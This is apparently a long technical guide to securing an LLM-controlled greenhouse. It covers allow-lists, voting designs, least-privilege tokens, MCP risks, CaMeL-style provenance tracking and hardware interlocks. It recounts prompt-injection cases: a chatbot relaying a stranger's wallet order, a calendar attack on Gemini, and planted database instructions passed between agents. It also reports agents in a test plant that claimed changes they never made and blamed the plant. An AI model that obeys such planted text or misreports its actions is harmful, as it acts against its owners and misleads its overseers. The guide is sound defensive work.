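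The most direct defence is an allow-list, a list of the accounts whose posts the software will accept. If only the owner and two neighbours are on the greenhouse's list, ordinary software can discard all other posts before they reach the model. The software should check each account's permanent ID number, because anyone can copy a display name. The model should not do this check, because a post can include a false claim about who wrote it.

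An allow-list cannot confirm that the words in a post came from the account's owner. Grok's account was authorised to command its wallet, but a stranger had supplied the order. Quotes and replies can also bring other people's words into the model's input. If a neighbour answers an attacker's post with "lovely idea", the model may receive the whole thread, so the software should pass on only the neighbour's own words.

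Someone who steals a neighbour's account also gets the neighbour's place on the list. Two-step login makes theft harder, and the owner can limit the damage by allowing neighbours to send only low-risk commands. Commands that could do more harm, such as changing the heater's target, should come through the home platform's own app, not a social network.

A genuine post can also do harm if the software handles it twice. The network may deliver the same notification again, or the greenhouse's program may restart and reread the day's mentions. Repeating ten old requests would put another 100 litres on the beds. The software can prevent this by saving the ID of every post it has handled and ignoring posts more than, say, ten minutes old. Saved IDs won't stop someone from copying an old request into a new post, but the allow-list will reject the copy unless it comes from an approved account.

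Some networks let people edit posts, so a post can change after the software checks it. If the software approves "one minute of water, please" and then fetches the post again for the model, the new version may ask for an hour. The software should save one copy, check it and give that same copy to the model. The saved copy also helps people investigate an incident. The Morse code post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it, and a greenhouse owner who kept no copy could have the same problem.

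Bots can trigger each other without anyone intending it. Suppose the greenhouse's account automatically thanks everyone who mentions it, and another bot replies to every message it receives. Each reply mentions the greenhouse, which starts another run and another thank-you. If each run waters for a minute, 100 rounds empty the tank, although a person wrote only the first post. The software should ignore replies to its own automatic messages and limit how many runs one conversation can start.

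It is safer to accept only accounts on the allow-list, and keep chatbots off it, than to block particular bots, because a block on Grok doesn't stop another chatbot that repeats text on request. Bankr's rewrite is a reason for the builder to write down whichever rule they choose and check it again after every change to the software.

### One run per post or one vote a day

An allow-list protects the greenhouse by excluding most of the public, so an owner who wants everyone to take part has to change what a post can do instead.

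In the simplest design, every accepted post runs the pump for one minute, so 100 posts empty a full tank. The owner could instead hold posts until the model's next half-hourly run and allow one minute of water per run. A thousand posts between two runs would then have no more effect than one, but the pump could still run 48 times a day.

A daily vote reduces the risk much further. Suppose people vote for 30, 40 or 50 litres, and at 6 p.m. the software counts the votes and runs the pump for three, four or five minutes. The table compares the three designs, assuming an attacker controls every post and the tank starts full.

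| Design | Most water in a day | Time to empty the tank |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of water per post | 1,000 litres, the whole tank | 100 minutes |
| At most one minute per half-hourly run | 480 litres | About two days |
| Daily vote on 30, 40 or 50 litres | 50 litres | 20 days |

With a vote, extra posts cannot add more water than the largest option allows, but they can change which option wins. In the Reddit vote of 138 to 122, 17 fake accounts voting no would have reversed the result. In the greenhouse, fake votes might change the amount from 40 litres to 50, which does little damage. The choice of options therefore matters more than the fairness of the count. If "no water" were an option, a determined group could win every day and kill the plants, so every option should be one the beds can survive daily for as long as the owner might be away.

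The vote also works best when ordinary software counts it, for example through the network's own poll feature. Planted text then can't change the count, because no model does the counting. The model can still write the daily post and explain the soil readings to voters. If the owner wants it to interpret free comments such as "they look thirsty to me", someone could post an instruction to count every comment as a vote for 50 litres. If the model followed it, the result would be wrong, but the beds would still get at most 50 litres, provided the software accepts only the three listed amounts.

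A daily vote is too slow for a heatwave that begins at noon, so the greenhouse still needs its timed checks. The model should not read posts during them. Voting also takes away some of the fun, because visitors no longer see their own post start the pump. The owner can instead let them control something harmless, such as a lamp that changes colour with each post, as CheerLights does. The owner can also add a pause of a few seconds between changes so that a burst of posts does not make the lamp flash.

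## Restricting which devices and commands the model can reach

The daily vote is safe because ordinary software accepts only three amounts of water, whatever people post. The builder can restrict the rest of the system in a similar way. The greenhouse's model still has a general command for the pump, and it has the same permissions whether the timer or a stranger triggers it.

The security principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the access it needs. To apply it to a model that controls devices, the builder exposes only the necessary devices, separates permission to read a device's state from permission to change it, replaces general commands with narrow ones, gives each trigger its own credentials and makes permissions expire.

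### Devices and commands

Suppose the greenhouse shares a home automation platform with the owner's house. A model connected to the whole platform can also reach the oven, the cameras and the front door, which it does not need for growing tomatoes. The builder should start with an empty list of permitted devices and settings and add only the soil and air sensors, the pump, the thermostat's target temperature and perhaps a lamp, so that the model cannot switch on the oven even by mistake.

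The same caution applies to MCP servers. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server offered a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after its second use with one that got the agent to expose messages from the trusted server. A free "plant facts" server could interfere with a pump in the same way. The builder should therefore connect few servers, save a copy of the approved tool descriptions, and have the software reject any change until a person has read it.

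Most of the greenhouse's runs end without watering, so the model needs permission to read far more often than permission to switch devices. According to the NSA, many MCP systems have no authentication at all, and those that do often lack separate permissions for reading and changing things. *Google Home / Nest MCP Server*, a small community project, always allows reading but blocks every device command until the owner changes a setting. Read access still needs limits, because a camera or a log of door openings can show when a house is empty.

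The next step is to narrow the commands. Suppose the pump feeds four beds through separate valves, and each bed needs 10 litres a day. The original command accepts any number of seconds. A narrower command, such as "water bed 2 for 60 seconds", accepts only a bed number from 1 to 4 and a time of up to 60 seconds.

| What the software accepts | Most water from one call | Most water in a day |
|---|---|---|
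| Run the pump for any number of seconds | 1,000 litres, the whole tank | 1,000 litres |
| Water one bed for up to 60 seconds | 10 litres | 1,000 litres, in 100 calls |
| The same, but once per bed per day | 10 litres | 40 litres |

Limiting each call does little unless the system also limits the number of calls. Ordinary software has to keep this count, because the model could lose track or believe a post that claims nobody has watered today.

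The NSA advises developers to check each call against a schema, the expected range of values and the situation in which the call will run. A call to water bed 2 for one minute passes the first two checks but fails the third if the bed is already soaked. Developers should also avoid parameters that accept free text or program code, because a tool called "water bed" with a field for extra instructions could become a general command again.

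### Credentials that differ and expire

A token is a long string of characters that a program presents, like a password, to prove that it has permission. If every run of the greenhouse model uses the same token, the controller cannot distinguish a timed check from a run that a stranger started. The builder can create one token that allows watering and another that allows only recording a vote and changing the lamp's colour. The software then chooses the token according to what triggered the run.

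The model should never see either token, because an attacker could plant text that instructs it to reveal them. The documentation for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform, warns that a token in a plain configuration file can end up in backups or in a folder that the assistant can read. An openHAB token has the permissions of the user who created it, so openHAB recommends creating a separate user with limited permissions for the assistant.

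Many developers handle tokens carelessly. The security company Astrix analyzed 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% relied on static keys or tokens, which keep working until someone replaces them (cited in Doerrfeld, 2026, *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*). Only 8.5% used OAuth, a sign-in method in which the user approves access on the platform's own page and the agent's software then receives a token.

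MCP itself does not solve this problem. The NSA points out that authorisation is optional in the protocol and that the core specification does not require tokens to expire. Dhamsania (2026) adds in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. If a server "supports MCP", a builder still has to check which version it follows and whether it requires a login.

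Expiry limits how long a stolen token or a forgotten permission can be used. If the owner lets a neighbour run the pump during a two-week holiday, the permission should end automatically on the day the owner returns. Single commands can expire too. The NSA recommends putting an expiry time on messages and protecting them against replay, so that someone who records a watering command cannot send it again a week later.

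A permission that expires at the wrong time can also do harm. If the timer's token expires while the owner is away, the beds get no water. The software should renew that token automatically and alert the owner if renewal fails. Temporary permissions, such as the neighbour's, should expire without renewal.

### One token for 7,000 vacuums

A flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuums shows how much damage one badly checked credential can allow. Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* recounts that Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers.

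The servers accepted his token for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see their serial numbers, battery levels and maps of people's homes, and in some cases live pictures and sound. DJI said the cause was a permission fault on its servers and issued a partial fix. It fully closed the gap only after journalists showed that access was still possible, and sent out automatic updates in early 2026. Tech Times reports no major misuse.

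The servers correctly accepted Azdoufal's genuine token but did not check which vacuums belonged to him. With that check, his experiment would have reached only his own vacuum. Nobody had planted text or hijacked a model.

The same fault could affect a company that sold the greenhouse kit to 7,000 growers and controlled every pump through one server. With the original pump command, an attacker with a single token could release 7 million litres. Limiting each bed to a minute a day would reduce that to 280,000 litres a day, but the attacker could still reach every customer. The company can test for this fault by logging in as one test customer, trying to operate a second test customer's pump, and confirming that the server refuses. A single owner can avoid the risk by keeping the controller on a local network that doesn't go through a supplier's server.

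### Google Home and Home Assistant

Google opened Home MCP to early access on 16 September 2026. An agent that connects to it can reach every device in the home and the home's event history, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). At first, only US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan could use it.

To connect an agent, the user creates a project on Google's cloud service, enables the Home interface, sets up an OAuth consent screen and obtains an identifier and a secret for the agent. Google suggests asking the agent to do this configuration, but the agent would then be setting up its own permissions, so the owner should check the result.

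Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* reports that Google blocks outside agents from unlocking doors, opening garage doors or disarming security alarms. These blocks still work after an attacker has taken over the agent. But they cover actions that are dangerous in most homes, and Google cannot know what a particular owner has plugged in. A smart plug might power a reading lamp or a 2-kilowatt greenhouse heater, and the same command turns on either.

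Google's developer documentation warns that, depending on the agent, connecting one "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". An older, undated Google help page tells users not to create home routines that could cause injury or harm if they fail to start or stop. By that standard, a Google Home routine should not be the only thing keeping a greenhouse above freezing.

Home Assistant gives its owner more control, though its defaults are broad. Its documentation page *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools as of late November 2026. "Device control" lets a model read and operate only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The other set, "Home Assistant", lets a model read everything, including logs and history, and perform any action.

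| | Google Home MCP, September 2026 | Home Assistant, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent can reach | Every device and its event history | By default, everything; with "Device control" alone, only exposed devices |
| Who can connect an agent | US subscribers to one plan, after approving access | By default, administrators only |
| Actions it blocks | Unlocking doors, opening garage doors, disarming alarms | By default, none; in read-only mode, any tool that can change something |

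An agent that connects through Home Assistant's main address gets both sets of tools by default, along with any that the owner's add-ons supply later. An owner who exposes a single lamp could assume that the agent can operate nothing else, when the second set lets it control the whole house. To prevent this, the owner has to turn off "Expose all AI tools" and select only "Device control".

The requirement for an administrator account is also on by default. It limits who can connect an agent but not what the agent can do, and the agent then works with an administrator's login. The owner can select only "Device control", then turn the requirement off and connect the agent through an ordinary account.

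A read-only option removes every tool that can change something, but it is off by default and applies only to the main address. Each set of tools also has its own address, where the option has no effect, so turning on read-only mode does not restrict an agent that uses the "Device control" address. In the greenhouse, a model that only writes reports could use the main address in read-only mode, and the timed run could use the "Device control" address. The owner should also test whether a login created for one address works at the other.

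If an owner set up the connection before the "Expose all" and administrator options existed, an update leaves both off. Two homes with the same software version can then have different permissions.

openHAB leaves its riskiest options off by default, including full access to its programming interface and permission to run scripts. Even so, the default tools allow an assistant to create automation rules and delete items. An owner who wants a model to do no more than water one bed would have to restrict any of these three platforms further. Home Assistant makes this fairly easy, because an owner can expose a function as well as a device. The owner could expose "water bed 2 for a minute" and keep the pump's own switch hidden.

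### When the model has read untrusted text

Least privilege limits what a command can do, but a valid credential does not show whose words led to the command. Gemini had permission to switch on the boiler, and Grok's account had permission to move the tokens. A further rule addresses this by limiting a model that has read untrusted text to physical actions that would be acceptable if a stranger chose them, such as changing the colour of a lamp.

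The simplest way to apply the rule is a policy check on the sequence of tool calls. The software keeps a marker for each run and sets it when the model receives a post, an email or anything else a stranger could have written. It then refuses every call to the pump or heater for the rest of the run. The model can read the sensors and water a bed before it looks at the posts, but it cannot water afterwards. Any note it saves after reading the posts must carry the marker too.

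This check would have stopped the calendar attack on Gemini, because the marker would still have been set when the user said "thanks". It would also have blocked a legitimate request to use the boiler if the user had asked about the day's meetings earlier in the same conversation. This is a minor problem in the greenhouse, because the next timed run starts without a marker within half an hour.

Another way, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is to use one model to read untrusted text and another to act. The reading model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a post cannot make it run the pump. The acting model can call tools but sees only trusted instructions.

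The reading model should return a value in a fixed form, such as a number or one item from a short list, because a free-form summary could carry a stranger's words to the acting model. The stranger can still influence which value it returns.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, combines the two models with code that tracks the origin of every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the greenhouse's owner asks the system to give bed 2 as much water as today's visitors suggest. Before anything reads a post, the acting model turns the request into a short program:

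1. Fetch today's posts.
2. Ask the reading model how many seconds of water they suggest.
3. Water bed 2 for that many seconds.

Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It gives the posts to the reading model and stores the answer without showing it to the acting model. A post with an instruction to heat to 45 °C can change only the number of seconds. It cannot add a heater command, because the program is already complete.

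The interpreter labels that number with its source and who may see it. Before step 3, a policy written as ordinary code checks the call and its labels, then allows or refuses the call. The builder could set the policy to refuse every duration that comes from a post, or to accept those of up to 60 seconds.

Untrusted text can also influence which part of a program runs. If the acting model had written "if visitors say the soil is dry, water all four beds", a stranger could trigger that step by posting that the soil is dry. The stranger could not add a new step, but every step that depends on a post has to be safe for strangers to trigger.

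CaMeL checks each call only when it is about to happen, so a program can complete several steps before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then uses an established checking tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. A rule for the greenhouse could be

AG(call_water_bed ⇒ seconds_trusted)

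where AG means "at every point on every path". In words, whenever the program waters a bed, the number of seconds must come from a trusted source. A value calculated from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. The three-step program above would fail, because its duration comes from a model that read posts. CaMeLoT would report the failing path to the acting model, which could try again with a fixed duration of 60 seconds.

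The check treats a loop as if it might repeat any number of times, so it would catch a plan that waters once for every post, but it can also reject a harmless plan. CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, such as a "pump off" after every "pump on". Passing this check proves only that the program contains the command, not that the command will reach the pump.

### Several agents, and the cost of protection

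CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages and one coordinated the work. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

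The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user. It sent the email as well as the Slack message. The calendar attack on Gemini also relied on text that one agent passed to another.

The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system of this kind with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this weakness, even if every agent is secure on its own. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and a separate channel for data, which that model never sees.

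The researchers tested the designs on simulated tasks with planted instructions, using five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attacker who knew that CaMeL ran separately in each agent could aim for the gap between agents, as the researchers did with the job applicants, and might succeed more than 0.2% of the time. The researchers also ran CaMeL without its data policies, so the tests do not measure how well those policies would stop a stranger from changing a value given in seconds.

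Protection makes the agents less useful. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models and tended to be larger with weaker ones, which matters to an owner who chooses a cheap model. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or warnings added to the prompt. A few extra seconds hardly affect a tomato bed, but they could rule out CaMeL for a moving robot. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the faster methods generally depend on the model's learned behaviour and so cannot guarantee anything.

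The rule makes some tasks impossible, however capable the model is. An owner cannot ask the system to "do whatever the plumber's email recommends", because the email's contents would then determine the system's actions. The owner has to read the email and give the instruction personally.

### The two triggers in the greenhouse

The noon run starts with the timer's token, and the model reads no posts. The model needs tonight's forecast, but a weather page is untrusted text, so ordinary software can fetch the page and pass on only the expected minimum temperature. That number could be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. The model may therefore choose which bed to water and what temperature to set, using only the narrow commands.

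The stranger's 12:50 post asking for water starts a different run with the other token. CaMeL begins with a request from a trusted user, but this run has none. The builder can solve this by writing the program in advance as ordinary code. The only model involved has no tools and classifies the post as a vote for 30, 40 or 50 litres, a choice of lamp colour, or neither. This post names no amount, so it counts as neither and the pump stays off.

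| | What the timed run may change | What a public post may change |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Up to 60 seconds for each bed, once a day | One vote for 30, 40 or 50 litres at 6 p.m. |
| Temperature target | Any value from 12 to 25 °C | Nothing |
| Lamp | Nothing | The colour |
| Public reply | Nothing | Which of a few fixed sentences the software sends |
| The model's saved notes | May read and add to them | Nothing |
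| Schedule, tools and permissions | Nothing | Nothing |

The replies use fixed wording because another bot might obey a free-form reply, as Bankr's bot obeyed Grok. The ban on saved notes keeps a stranger's words out of the next scheduled run.

Even if attackers won every vote and the timed model also watered every bed for no reason, the beds would get 90 litres a day, and a full tank would last 11 days.

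The restrictions also block some useful help. A visitor might truthfully post that the hose has come loose and water is pouring onto the path. The post cannot stop the pump, so the software should forward it to the owner. The builder could also let a public warning pause the pump for an hour. A false alarm would then only delay watering, but strangers could keep the beds dry by repeating it. The software should therefore accept only one pause a day.

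## Setting limits that the model cannot change

Most of the restrictions described so far depend on software that runs between the model and the controller. A bug in that software, a careless update or a stolen password could still let through a command to run the pump for 6,000 seconds. The final limits should therefore be built into the controller and the wiring, where the model cannot change them.

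An interlock is a physical mechanism or programmed rule outside the model that blocks an unsafe action whatever the model outputs. It should be simple. A rule such as "stop the pump after 120 seconds" depends on one number, so the builder can list everything the rule will do and test it at 119, 120 and 121 seconds. The rule does not process language, so a cleverly worded post cannot affect it. A second language model that checks the first one's plans, as in PROTEA, can catch hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also misjudge them.

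The builder also has to choose where to store the rule. If the two-minute limit is an automation on the home platform, an agent with permission to edit automations could delete it. The agent cannot change a limit stored on the pump's own controller if changing it requires plugging in a cable.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A builder could instead write the limits into the model's instructions. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, compared the two approaches at Argonne National Laboratory, where an agent analyses X-ray data and can move motors. They wrote 50 scenarios and gave them to four models. In each scenario, the only right response was to refuse, for example when told to move a motor beyond its range or to ignore all limits.

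When the safety rules were in a prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, and every model failed at least once. Nine of the 15 were very large single moves and four were positions out of range. The researchers then put the rules into the code that sends motor commands, as five checks (position, limit switches, size of move, speed and duration), and no dangerous command got through.

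The motors were simulated, and the code had a zero failure rate because its checks cover the hazards in the scenarios. This result shows that code applies its rules every time, but not that the rules cover every hazard. The prompt's 7.5% failure rate comes from hostile requests, so ordinary use should produce fewer failures, although strangers can also send the greenhouse hostile requests.

### Eight limits for the greenhouse

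| Limit | How it works | Setting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum run time | The controller stops the pump after a set time | 2 minutes | Many short commands add up |
| Daily quota | The controller adds up running time and refuses more | 6 minutes | A restart erases the total |
| Minimum interval | The controller refuses a new start too soon after the last | 10 minutes | It delays a second watering that the beds need |
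| Allowed range for targets | The thermostat rejects values outside the range | 12 to 25 °C | A value inside the range can still be wrong |
| Float switch | A float sinks with the water and cuts the pump's power | 50 litres left in the tank | The float sticks |
| Thermal cut-out | A metal strip bends when hot and breaks the heater's circuit | Above the heater's normal temperature | The contacts weld together |
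| Watchdog timer | A separate timer cuts the pump's power unless the controller keeps resetting it | 60 seconds | Part of a frozen program goes on resetting it |
| Manual off switch | A person cuts the power | Beside the door | Nobody is there to use it |

The first three limits work together. With a two-minute cap, one bad command can use at most 20 litres, but 50 such commands in a row would still empty the tank. The interval slows the draining, and the quota stops it before the tank is empty. The next table assumes a full tank and leaves out the float switch.

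| Limits in force | Most water from one command | Most water in a day | Time to empty the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 litres | 1,000 litres | 100 minutes |
| Two-minute cap | 20 litres | 1,000 litres | 100 minutes |
| Cap and ten-minute interval | 20 litres | 1,000 litres | About 8 hours |
| Cap, interval and six-minute quota | 20 litres | 60 litres | More than 16 days |

The quota should cover any 24-hour period, not a calendar day. If it reset at midnight, an attacker could use one day's allowance just before and the next day's just after, and put 120 litres on the beds in under an hour. The controller should also keep its running total in memory that survives a power cut. Otherwise anyone who can restart the controller gets another six minutes each time.

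The model's timed watering and the public vote share this allowance, so together they can deliver 60 litres instead of 90. A winning vote for 50 litres needs five minutes of pumping, which is longer than the cap allows, so the software has to split it into 75-second runs, one for each bed, ten minutes apart.

The equipment can also set a limit. In the plant box that Rasheed and colleagues built, GPT-4o could never get more than 100 watts from the heater, because that was the heater's maximum. The greenhouse owner could fit a narrower hose to limit the flow, or feed the pump from a 200-litre tank so that no software fault could release more than 200 litres before someone refilled it.

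### Too much on one bed, or none at all

The daily quota of 60 litres is enough to water all four beds for a day and a half, or one bed for six days. The controller should therefore limit each bed to 15 litres a day. The four limits add up to the quota, so no bed can use another's share. A stuck valve can still defeat these limits, because the controller times the watering of each bed but does not measure where the water goes.

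None of these limits helps if the model withholds water. *Mímir*, the irrigation agent described earlier, illustrates the problem. Its software calculates the most water that the soil can take:

maximum irrigation = field capacity − water already in the soil − expected rain

Field capacity is the water that soil holds after the excess has drained away. In one example, field capacity was 71.8 millimetres, the soil held 19.7 millimetres and no rain was due, so the most water that could be added was 52.1 millimetres. The model proposed 8 millimetres and reduced this to zero after two rounds of simulation, so the limit did not affect either figure.

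The researchers tested the system on past weather and soil records, using a penalty score that combines water use, plant stress, runoff and water lost below the roots. Removing the limits on execution raised the penalty from 147.2 to 259.9 but barely changed average water use, which suggests that the limits prevented occasional serious mistakes. In a separate test, removing the simulator raised the penalty from 149.5 to 730.5 while irrigation fell from 3.29 to 0.45 millimetres. This left the plants short of water, which an upper limit on irrigation cannot correct.

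Unlike a fixed cap, the formula is also vulnerable to forecast errors. If the forecast wrongly predicted 52.1 millimetres of rain, the maximum would fall to zero, and the limit itself would keep the soil dry.

The greenhouse needs a minimum daily amount of water as well as a maximum. The lowest option in the public vote, 30 litres a day, is enough to keep the beds alive, so the controller can use that as the minimum. At 8 p.m. it adds up the water each bed has received over the past 24 hours and tops up any bed that has had less than 7.5 litres. It estimates these amounts from pumping time and ignores the soil sensors, which might be stuck at "wet". Whatever the model does, the beds then get between 30 and 60 litres a day, as long as the tank has water and the pump, hose and valves work. A flow meter would reveal a blocked hose.

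### The heater and the vent

The range of 12 to 25 °C rules out a target of 45 °C, but the model could still switch the target between 12 and 25 °C every half hour. The builder can limit each change to 3 °C and allow only one change an hour. Raising the target from 12 to 25 °C then takes five changes over at least four hours, which gives the owner time to notice.

The thermal cut-out protects against a different fault, a jammed relay that keeps the heater on. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* advises against protective trips that reset themselves unless there is a good reason. With a self-resetting cut-out, a faulty heater could overheat, cool down and overheat again all night.

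A cut-out that needs a manual reset can cause harm if the builder puts it in the wrong place. If it measures the air in the greenhouse and trips at 40 °C, the sun could trip it on a hot afternoon, and the heater would then stay off during a frost that night. A cut-out fixed to the heater's casing trips only if the heater overheats. It should also alert the owner when it trips.

A motorized vent can close on someone's hand, so it needs a weak motor or a pressure-sensitive edge that reverses the motor on contact. An ordinary off switch is not enough, because it would stop the vent with the hand still caught in it.

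### When the controller or the model stops

A run-time cap doesn't work if the controller that counts the seconds freezes, as the hobbyist's indoor garden controller did. The watchdog timer is a separate circuit that cuts the pump's power if the controller's program goes 60 seconds without resetting the timer. The program normally resets it every ten seconds. If the program froze with the pump running, the beds would get at most ten more litres of water before the power was cut.

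The reset command has to come at the end of a complete cycle of the program, after the controller has read its sensors and checked its limits. If a background routine sends it, the resets can continue after everything else has stopped.

The model needs a watchdog with a much longer timeout, because it runs only every 30 minutes. It often rightly orders nothing, so the software can send the controller a "run complete" message after each scheduled run. If no message arrives for 65 minutes, the model has missed two runs, and the controller switches to a fixed watering schedule and a fixed temperature target.

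### Why protection has to be independent

The model gets the water level from the greenhouse's tank gauge. The builder could add a rule that stops the pump when the gauge reads 50 litres, but if the gauge sticks at 300, neither the model nor the rule will stop the pump when the water runs low. The float switch avoids this because it has its own sensor and cuts the pump's power directly.

In December 2005 a shared sensor contributed to a disaster at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, describes a petrol tank with a level gauge and a separate high-level switch. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was filling. Its three alarms were set at different levels, but they all relied on the gauge's reading, so none sounded.

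The separate switch should then have closed the pipeline valves. It had a lever for testing, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The maintenance contractor thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and had not fitted it, so the switch did not work. Petrol overflowed from 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded soon after six. More than 40 people were injured.

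The gauge at Buncefield had been sticking on and off since August, and nobody had dealt with the cause. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the investigators later called for independent, automatic protection against overfilling, so that safety would not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives designers several ways to stop one fault from disabling two protections: different technologies, separate power supplies, separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical distance. A builder can run control and protection on one controller, but it is then harder to show that they are independent.

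For the greenhouse, this means a float switch with its own contacts in the pump's power line, wired so that a broken wire stops the pump. Algae or a tangled cable can still hold the float up, so every month the owner should push the float down, check that the pump stops, and then check that the float moves freely again. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* likewise warns that level switches with test levers may not work if the tester fails to lock the lever back in place.

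### When "off" is harmful

A fail-safe state is the state a device enters when commands stop or make no sense. The builder chooses the state that would do the least harm. For the garden pump it is "off", because the plants can wait until the evening top-up. For other devices, the builder compares the harm of leaving the device on with the harm of leaving it off for the longest time that might pass before someone arrives.

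For the heater, the answer is "off" in mild weather and "on" in a frost. The builder can connect a simple frost thermostat alongside the main one, so that the heater follows this rule:

heater on = (main thermostat calls for heat OR air is below 5 °C) AND the cut-out has not tripped

The frost thermostat works without a controller, model or internet connection. It switches on at 5 °C because the air temperature can fall from there to freezing in under 40 minutes. The cut-out comes last in the rule because a fire is worse than a lost crop.

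*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a test in an occupied house of two heating controllers, one of which learned from experience. A fixed rule outside both controllers prohibited any thermostat setting below 17 °C.

For an air pump that keeps fish alive, the fail-safe state is "on". The builder can use a relay that connects the power when it receives no signal, so a crashed controller leaves the pump running. The time limit also has to apply to how long the pump is off rather than how long it runs, with an automatic restart after perhaps five minutes to allow for cleaning.

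Neither arrangement works in a power cut. The fish need a battery-powered pump, and the tomatoes need a heater that burns fuel or an alarm that can wake the owner. Someone who turns everything off at the manual switch to repair a hose may also forget to turn the frost heating back on. Separate switches for the pump and heater reduce that risk.

### The agencies' advice on failsafes

In the failsafe section of their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies tell operators of industrial plants to ensure that AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Adding AI creates new ways for a plant to fail, so operators should include these in their existing safety and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

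The agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also tell operators to set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. They do not give values because each sector has its own safe states and procedures. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which would make manual control a weak fallback.

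Research systems differ in how many invalid or unsafe outputs they allow before intervening. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which controls heating and cooling in a simulated building, switches to fixed rules after a single invalid response, without asking the model to try again. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) allows a robot's model a limited number of unsafe commands before stopping it.

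The greenhouse could switch to its fixed schedule after five refused commands in a row. An attacker who can make the model issue bad commands could then force this change, so the schedule has to be one the plants can tolerate for days.

### Checkers in front of real equipment

Few researchers have tested such limits on working machinery. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 15 papers on language models that control heating, ventilation and cooling, and 12 of them used only simulations.

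One exception is a test plant for very dry air at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change one setting per run, through software that checked every command. The software refused settings not on the run's list, values outside the permitted range, and changes that were too large or came too soon after the last one. It also limited the total change within an hour and within a run, and checked whether a person had recently changed something on the plant.

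Over 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands, and the software refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 named a setting that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a step. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 runs.

The refusal rate of 41% probably overstates how badly the agents behaved. The researchers had not told them which setting was allowed or what the limits were, so the agents could learn this only by having commands refused. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water temperature, which, according to the plant's own notes, should be adjusted together with the allowed setting. The commands were reasonable attempts at the task, but they would have reached the plant if nothing had blocked them.

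The checker's log recorded what happened, but the agents' own reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes, and when it saw that the setting had not moved, it blamed the plant.

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let Claude write its own programs for a physics laboratory that traps single ions. Each program first ran in a simulation, where software compared every voltage, frequency and pulse with the limits for the device involved. If a program used a device that the operator had not listed, the software blocked the program and referred it to a person. The agent could not use the most dangerous equipment. The software rejected any program that used the gas supply, and the oven that produces the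 atoms was not connected to the agent.

The laboratory's system had two gaps that a greenhouse builder could easily repeat. It stored its approval of each program, so an approved program could still run after the operator tightened the limits, unless the operator cancelled the approval. The simulation also assumed that the light detector always counted zero, so it checked only one path through any program whose actions depended on the count.

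### What the checker has to know

A checker also needs the current state of the equipment. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of rules for an industrial mixing tank that allow the command "switch the heater on" at 40 °C and forbid it at 92 °C. A checker that sees only the words of the command cannot get both cases right except by luck. If it allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one, so on average it gets one of the two right.

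The researchers tested four small open models on 15 such pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both halves right. When given only the text, one model allowed everything and another refused everything. Their accuracy was 34% and 66%, because two thirds of the cases were unsafe, but neither got any pair right. When given the rules and the readings, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right.

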